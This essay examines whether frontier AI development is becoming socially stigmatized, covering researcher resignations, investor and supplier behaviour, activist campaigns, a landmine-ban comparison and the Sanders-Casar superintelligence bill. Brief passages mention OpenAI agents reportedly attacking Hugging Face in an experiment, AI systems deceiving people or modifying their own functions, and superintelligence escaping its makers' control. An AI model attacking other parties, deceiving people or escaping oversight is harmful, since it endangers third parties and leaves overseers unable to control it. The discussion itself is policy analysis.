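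AI companies don't usually publish how many candidates turn them down or why. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, so some of them may have moved for moral reasons. If so, they continued to work on frontier models, but at a different company. These figures predate the resignations of 2026.

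American undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) connects the fall with AI and the disappearance of entry-level coding jobs, so the fall is not a sign that students find AI shameful. A shortage of graduates might eventually make researchers harder to hire, even if no one thought less of the work.

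### Researchers who left

The best evidence that frontier AI is losing prestige comes from people who resigned. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible developer, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Benton explained his own resignation two weeks after leaving, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), and wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls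 and slows down when it needs to.

These are three people, and the leading companies have thousands of employees. Public resignations also undercount moral refusals, because they leave out people who left quietly and people who never applied because the work seemed wrong. The total is therefore certainly higher than three, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it is in the tens or the thousands.

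The leavers' objections are more informative than their number. Benton expects AI companies to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society and wants "a lot more preparation" before superintelligence arrives. Preparation would not satisfy someone who considered building it taboo. His complaint is closer to the condemnation of drunk driving. He also has not shunned the field, since he was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

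On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further and asked safety-minded employees to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work." He admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and that after ChatGPT came out he could no longer play them down.

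Bengio fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm entrepreneur, and he is unusually well placed to be one. The taboo on geoengineering research broke when one eminent scientist ignored it, so perhaps an eminent scientist can also help to start a taboo. But his tone is gentle. He confesses to the same self-deception as his readers, which makes it easier for them to change their minds without humiliation, and he doesn't treat those who stay as disgraced. For a stigma to form, their former colleagues would have to stop inviting them to speak, or hesitate to hire them later.

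The obvious objection to his advice is that, like divestment, it removes the people with scruples. An employee who stays can run safety tests and argue against a premature release. But Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because each has too much to lose by falling behind. If so, a careful employee can win an argument about one test and have no effect on the race. Leaving also lets people speak more freely and deprives the company of a respected name. Whether leaving helps probably depends on the job. A company that loses its best safety researcher may carry on with worse safety, whereas losing someone who makes training more efficient slows the work, at least until the company finds a replacement. The three people who left in public were mostly known for their concern with safety.

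A change in the rate at which candidates accept job offers would be better evidence of stigma than any single resignation. If the rate fell after September 2026 at frontier developers but not at other companies offering similar pay, and fell among engineers who train models as well as safety researchers, stigma would be a plausible reason. The companies have this data but little reason to release it.

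### Investors, insurers and suppliers

Investors show little sign of disgust. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the Quinnipiac results alongside plans by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft to spend a combined $650 billion. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reports that in the fall OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion in a round that could value it at around $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public.

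Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks from AI. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Still, a company that expected investors to be morally repelled would hesitate to remind them that its product might end civilization. Investors who care only about returns have a reason to overlook the warning, because if civilization ended, their other shares would be worthless too.

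Large investors have excluded tobacco companies on moral grounds. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, decided to sell its tobacco shares in 2000. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded tobacco producers in 2010, and the French insurer AXA announced in 2016 that it would sell €1.8 billion of tobacco investments. If any large fund, bank or insurer has excluded frontier AI developers on moral grounds, it has attracted very little attention, and a refusal that few people hear about can't do much to disgrace a company. Small funds with religious or ethical mandates may well avoid AI, but the developers don't need their money.

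Investors would find it hard to exclude the companies that finance and build frontier AI, partly because these companies make up so much of the stock market that excluding them would be a large bet against it. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules for the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed them. One reason was a fear that the rules would force the fund to sell some of the largest American technology companies because of their work for Israel. A proposal to exclude the same companies over AI would meet the same resistance.

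Some insurers have backed away from AI because they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that several, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions may raise the cost of using AI, and perhaps of building it, but an insurer that would cover AI at a high enough premium has no taboo against it.

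Suppliers have become more closely tied to AI developers. Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so refusing to sell to them would hurt both its sales and its investments. That makes an open refusal like Mobay's unlikely unless the law or Nvidia's other customers require it.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on November 5. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, by Reuters (2026), reports that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. The first two worries are ordinary doubts about profit. Public hostility could affect investors through the third, but they would be responding to the prospect of new restrictions and need not feel any shame themselves.

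Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 65% to 24% in the March Quinnipiac University Poll, but it is unclear how much of that hostility is moral. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so people who objected to what the data center was for could not say so.

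## Campaigns to make building frontier AI shameful

Employees, investors and suppliers have shown little shame about frontier AI, and a growing number of campaigners want to change that. Most ask lawmakers for new rules, and only a few try to shame the people who build it. The campaigners have attracted far more attention since September 2026, but no legislature has passed the ban many of them want.

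### Who campaigns, and whom they blame

| Group | Main demand | Whom it mostly blames |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Companies racing to build it |
| ControlAI | A legal ban on superintelligence and binding rules for powerful systems | Companies, and governments that fail to act |
| PauseAI | A pause on the most advanced systems | Companies, and governments that let them race |
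| StopAI | A permanent ban | AI companies and the people who work for them |
| Pull the Plug | Democratic control and regulation of AI | Technology companies and the government |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze while Congress writes rules | Large technology companies |

The best-known appeal dates from October 22, 2025, when scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting its development until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories that autumn, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 by June 2026.

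The signatories range from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser, and they don't all object for the same reason. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the call was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Moore's objection is closer to a taboo, but the text both men signed would let development resume once its two conditions were met.

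Religious leaders could have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because people expect them to call things wrong and not just unsafe. Catholics helped defeat sterilization in Britain when many scientists supported it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI, though that isn't the same as calling for a ban. The institute also says its staff visited him in the fall of 2026.

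Staff at ControlAI, a British nonprofit, write to individual politicians they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three people. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The analysis ranks this among the fastest of nine British campaigns, but its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Friends of the Earth, which ran one of the other eight, secured a climate law after three and a half years.

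Politicians can sign ControlAI's statement without thinking badly of AI developers. The statement even cites the heads of leading AI companies as authorities on the risk. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. ControlAI has also drafted a stricter bill, which would punish developing superintelligence with large fines or prison. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

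PauseAI relies more on protest. Only two people attended its British branch's first demonstration, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, tens of thousands of people signed up within days. On November 21, about a thousand people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. If at least 20,000 people had signed up, no more than about one in twenty of them marched.

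StopAI is smaller and more confrontational. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, but Anthropic didn't stop building frontier models.

Other groups are angrier about existing AI. Hundreds of people joined London's March Against the Machines on December 5, 2026, carrying giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026). Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists stolen copyright, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage as grievances, but doesn't mention superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organizing over copyright, jobs and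 creative control. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. It organized walkouts across 50 cities and campuses on October 20, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office.

These grievances bring in people who would never protest against a hypothetical machine. But a company can settle many of them and keep building AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, and the settlement did not require it to stop training models.

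### The argument over whom to stigmatize

Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash in a 2023 essay and now wants to start one. If most of the world comes to believe that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, he wants people to immediately stigmatize everyone associated with building it, by calling them reckless and evil. He prefers this to waiting for the next election because he thinks AI companies' lobbying would delay any law for too long. The public can withdraw its admiration for developers even though it can't take away their salaries or shares. Miller says he isn't calling for violence.

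Oliver Habryka, who also favors severe social penalties, objected to the word "associated" because it could cover people who are trying to stop AI, many of whom have worked with the companies or know people there. He would penalize only those responsible for frontier development and not, for example, engineers who work on self-driving cars. Miller largely agreed, saying that he did not object to narrow AI and wanted to stigmatize people trying to build a "Sand God".

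An engineer who makes training runs more efficient is clearly responsible for frontier development, but a safety researcher is a more difficult case. She may be responsible too if the company couldn't release a model without her tests, even though she took the job to prevent a disaster. A campaigner who wants to slow development could ask whether the next model would arrive later if a particular person quit. By that standard, some safety researchers would be fair targets, but the company's caterers would not.

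Another participant in the exchange doubted that ostracism would work, because AI developers mostly socialize with other developers and like-minded technology enthusiasts. He preferred a boycott of the large technology companies. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people won't suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. Both objections are convincing. Someone whose closest friends admire the work can put up with a lot of disapproval from strangers, although developers also have parents, spouses and old teachers outside the industry.

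The main argument for staying on good terms with safety staff is that campaigners need them. Coxon's warning won PauseAI more recruits in days than three years of protests did. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence while still employed there. Employees who expected campaigners to treat them as villains would have less reason to speak up or pass on evidence of danger.

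A respected safety team makes its employer look responsible, which helps the company recruit and reassure politicians. Campaigners who praise the team may therefore be helping the company they are trying to shame. They could reduce this conflict by making it clear that the stigma ends when someone leaves the company.

### Threats and violence

Miller reasonably distinguishes stigma from violence, but campaigners who call some people a threat to everyone alive can't control how every listener reacts. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a possible threat from a man formerly associated with StopAI. The group said he had assaulted one of its members and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police.

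In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, the Associated Press and other news organizations reported. The fire injured nobody. Prosecutors alleged that he had written about the danger AI posed to humanity. PauseAI condemned the attack.

The attack had no obvious effect on attitudes to AI. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and the end of September. Those polls did not measure opinions of the campaigners, though. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics, such as blocking highways and damaging property, reduced support for several unrelated causes because observers identified less with the protesters. More violence could therefore stigmatize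 people who oppose AI and win sympathy for those who build it.

### How campaigners stigmatized the landmine

The campaign against antipersonnel landmines is an encouraging precedent because armies still used them routinely in the early 1990s. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and more than 120 did.

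The campaign against landmines gave a prominent role to people who had been maimed by them. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. The nearest equivalents for AI are parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths, some of whom testified to the US Senate in September 2025. Their stories are as moving as those of mine survivors, but the obvious remedy is a safer chatbot or an age limit. Superintelligence has no survivors who could campaign against it because it doesn't exist yet, and the worst warnings are that it would kill everyone.

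**Images.** In January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in a protective vest and visor, and newspapers around the world printed the picture. Anyone could see what a mine did to a child's leg. A data center looks like a warehouse, and a photograph of one doesn't show what happens inside. This may be why protesters carry puppets of billionaires, but the puppets make people angry at rich men more than at building AI.

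The campaign against landmines had one clear demand, a complete ban on using, making, storing and trading antipersonnel mines, with no exceptions. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea during the negotiations in Oslo, the other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. Different AI campaigners want a ban, a pause, a right to shut systems down, payment for artists or fewer data centers. Even the proposed ban on superintelligence is less clear than the mine ban, because scientists dispute the definition of superintelligence, while soldiers can recognize a mine.

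Richard Price, who traced the history of the taboo on gas, emphasizes in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners also attached the new prohibition on landmines to the old rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a buried mine cannot do. AI campaigners can appeal to a comparable rule, since people already condemn anyone who exposes others to deadly danger without their consent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does so when he complains, in Hardin's account, that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

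Landmine campaigners also had help from soldiers. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by military officers that found little evidence that mines had decided past battles, and fifteen retired American commanders publicly supported a ban. Governments could therefore give up mines without fearing defeat. Experts who warn about superintelligence, by contrast, usually describe it as the most powerful technology ever, which gives governments a reason to want it.

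The stigma against landmines also reached suppliers. Human Rights Watch contacted 47 American companies that had made mines or their parts, and reported in *Exposing the Source* (1997) that 17 had promised to stop. Motorola was one of them, but mines were a tiny part of its business, whereas AI has become a very large part of Nvidia's.

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines restrained even some countries that refused to join. For more than two decades afterward, the only documented American use of an antipersonnel mine was of a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. But in 2025 five democracies that were members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. A new taboo on frontier AI, which might decide wars, would be much harder to maintain than a well-established one on a weapon that costs a few dollars.

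### Do warnings of extinction flatter the builders?

Several critics think that warnings of extinction help AI companies more than they shame them, because anyone who claims to be building something that could end civilization also claims to be extraordinarily capable. In September 2026, the technology writer Brian Merchant argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the companies' own leaders had encouraged the story and that it left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He pointed out that the name "artificial intelligence" also began as a way to raise money. John McCarthy said he invented it to get funding for a summer study in 1956.

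The science writer Philip Ball similarly complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people can't understand. He thinks journalists accept frightening estimates because they assume the people making the technology know best.

The computer scientist Cal Newport wants to condemn the companies on other grounds. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he denies that anyone knows how to build superintelligence, but thinks the companies' belief in it makes them reckless. His example is an experiment in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. The charge of negligence holds even if Newport is wrong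 about how far away superintelligence is, as he may well be. It is also less flattering to the builders, because it makes them look careless and rather silly.

Campaigners answer that the builders' warnings amount to a confession. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let the companies continue if their leaders admit they are losing control. Many signatories of the 2025 statement try to make superintelligence sound pointless as well as dangerous. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools could provide the benefits people want.

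Each side has some historical support. In the 1920s the gas lobby exaggerated the power of its weapons to win funding, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. But OpenAI was planning an enormous fundraising round in the same season that researchers warned the company might help to kill everyone.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different version of the complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiment didn't measure what readers thought of the people who build AI,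 so it can't show whether the warnings shame or glamorize them. Researchers could test this by showing people either an extinction warning or an account of negligence, then asking whether they would be proud of a daughter who took a job at an AI company.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. They had announced it a week before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognition or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit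 plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

MeriTalk reports that the penalties include a "corporate death penalty", in which a court forces a company to dissolve, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such prison terms would treat building superintelligence as a grave crime, the kind of condemnation Miller wants. In public, though, the sponsors blame the owners. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes their aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control."

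Most voters supported the proposal when a pollster described it, but Fortune judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. One ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

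His group and ControlAI both support the narrower AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. The bill would require a way to shut down dangerous systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Congressman Lieu's office, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute justifying it partly as a means to "guarantee American leadership in AI". That argument may win Republican votes, but it also treats building advanced AI as something to be proud of.

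### Data centers and boycotts

Campaigners have had more success against data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in early 2026, while 21% were in favor. Strong opponents made up 31% of everyone surveyed. Opposition was lower than the 65% that Quinnipiac found in March, probably because Annenberg let people say they were neutral, and 30% did.

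Local governments have acted on this opposition. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue. In December the council of Chandler, also in Arizona, voted 7–0 against another, which former senator Kyrsten Sinema had urged it to approve. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion in projects in the second quarter of 2025.

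Refusals like these could restrict frontier AI development, because frontier models need enormous computing power. But a company can usually build somewhere else. After Tucson's vote, the developers of Project Blue kept planning to build on the same site, outside the city limits, with a design that needed less water. Enough refusals would still raise costs and cause delays, even if the neighbors only cared about their electricity bills. Politicians have started to connect opposition to data centers with concerns about AI itself. William Lawrence became the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan partly by addressing fears about data centers, and then called for a pause on both data centers and AI models, according to Common Dreams.

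Boycotts have mostly moved customers from one AI company to another. After OpenAI made a deal with the US Defense Department in February 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT. TechCrunch, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that the number of Americans deleting the app rose by 295% in a day. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. ChatGPT's audience still grew by about a third between February and December. The boycotters were punishing OpenAI for a particular decision, and many apparently did not object to using Anthropic's frontier model.

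### The campaign on the other side

The industry has far more money than its critics. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It spent some of that on advertisements against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favor regulation. Neither side was funding a campaign for a ban, so a politician can take money from either without having to call frontier AI shameful.

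In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry in little more than a year, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, which is one reason private members' bills fail.

President Trump attacked the campaigners' central idea in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and announced that the government would call the technology "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. This made a patriotic brand of a word that campaigners had spent years trying to make frightening. He doesn't reject every safeguard, though, as the Future of Life Institute noted in spring 2026 that he had endorsed an AI kill switch.

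Trump's main argument is competition. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that America was well ahead of China. Des Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, replies that no government has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all of them should be able to accept a prohibition. His reasoning holds if superintelligence would escape its makers' control. Trump assumes that the winner will be able to use it, and a government that sees even a 50% chance of this has a strong reason to continue.

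The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against countries that might build superintelligence. But its pause at home wouldn't wait for a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to it for that reason. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would leave both countries free to keep building.
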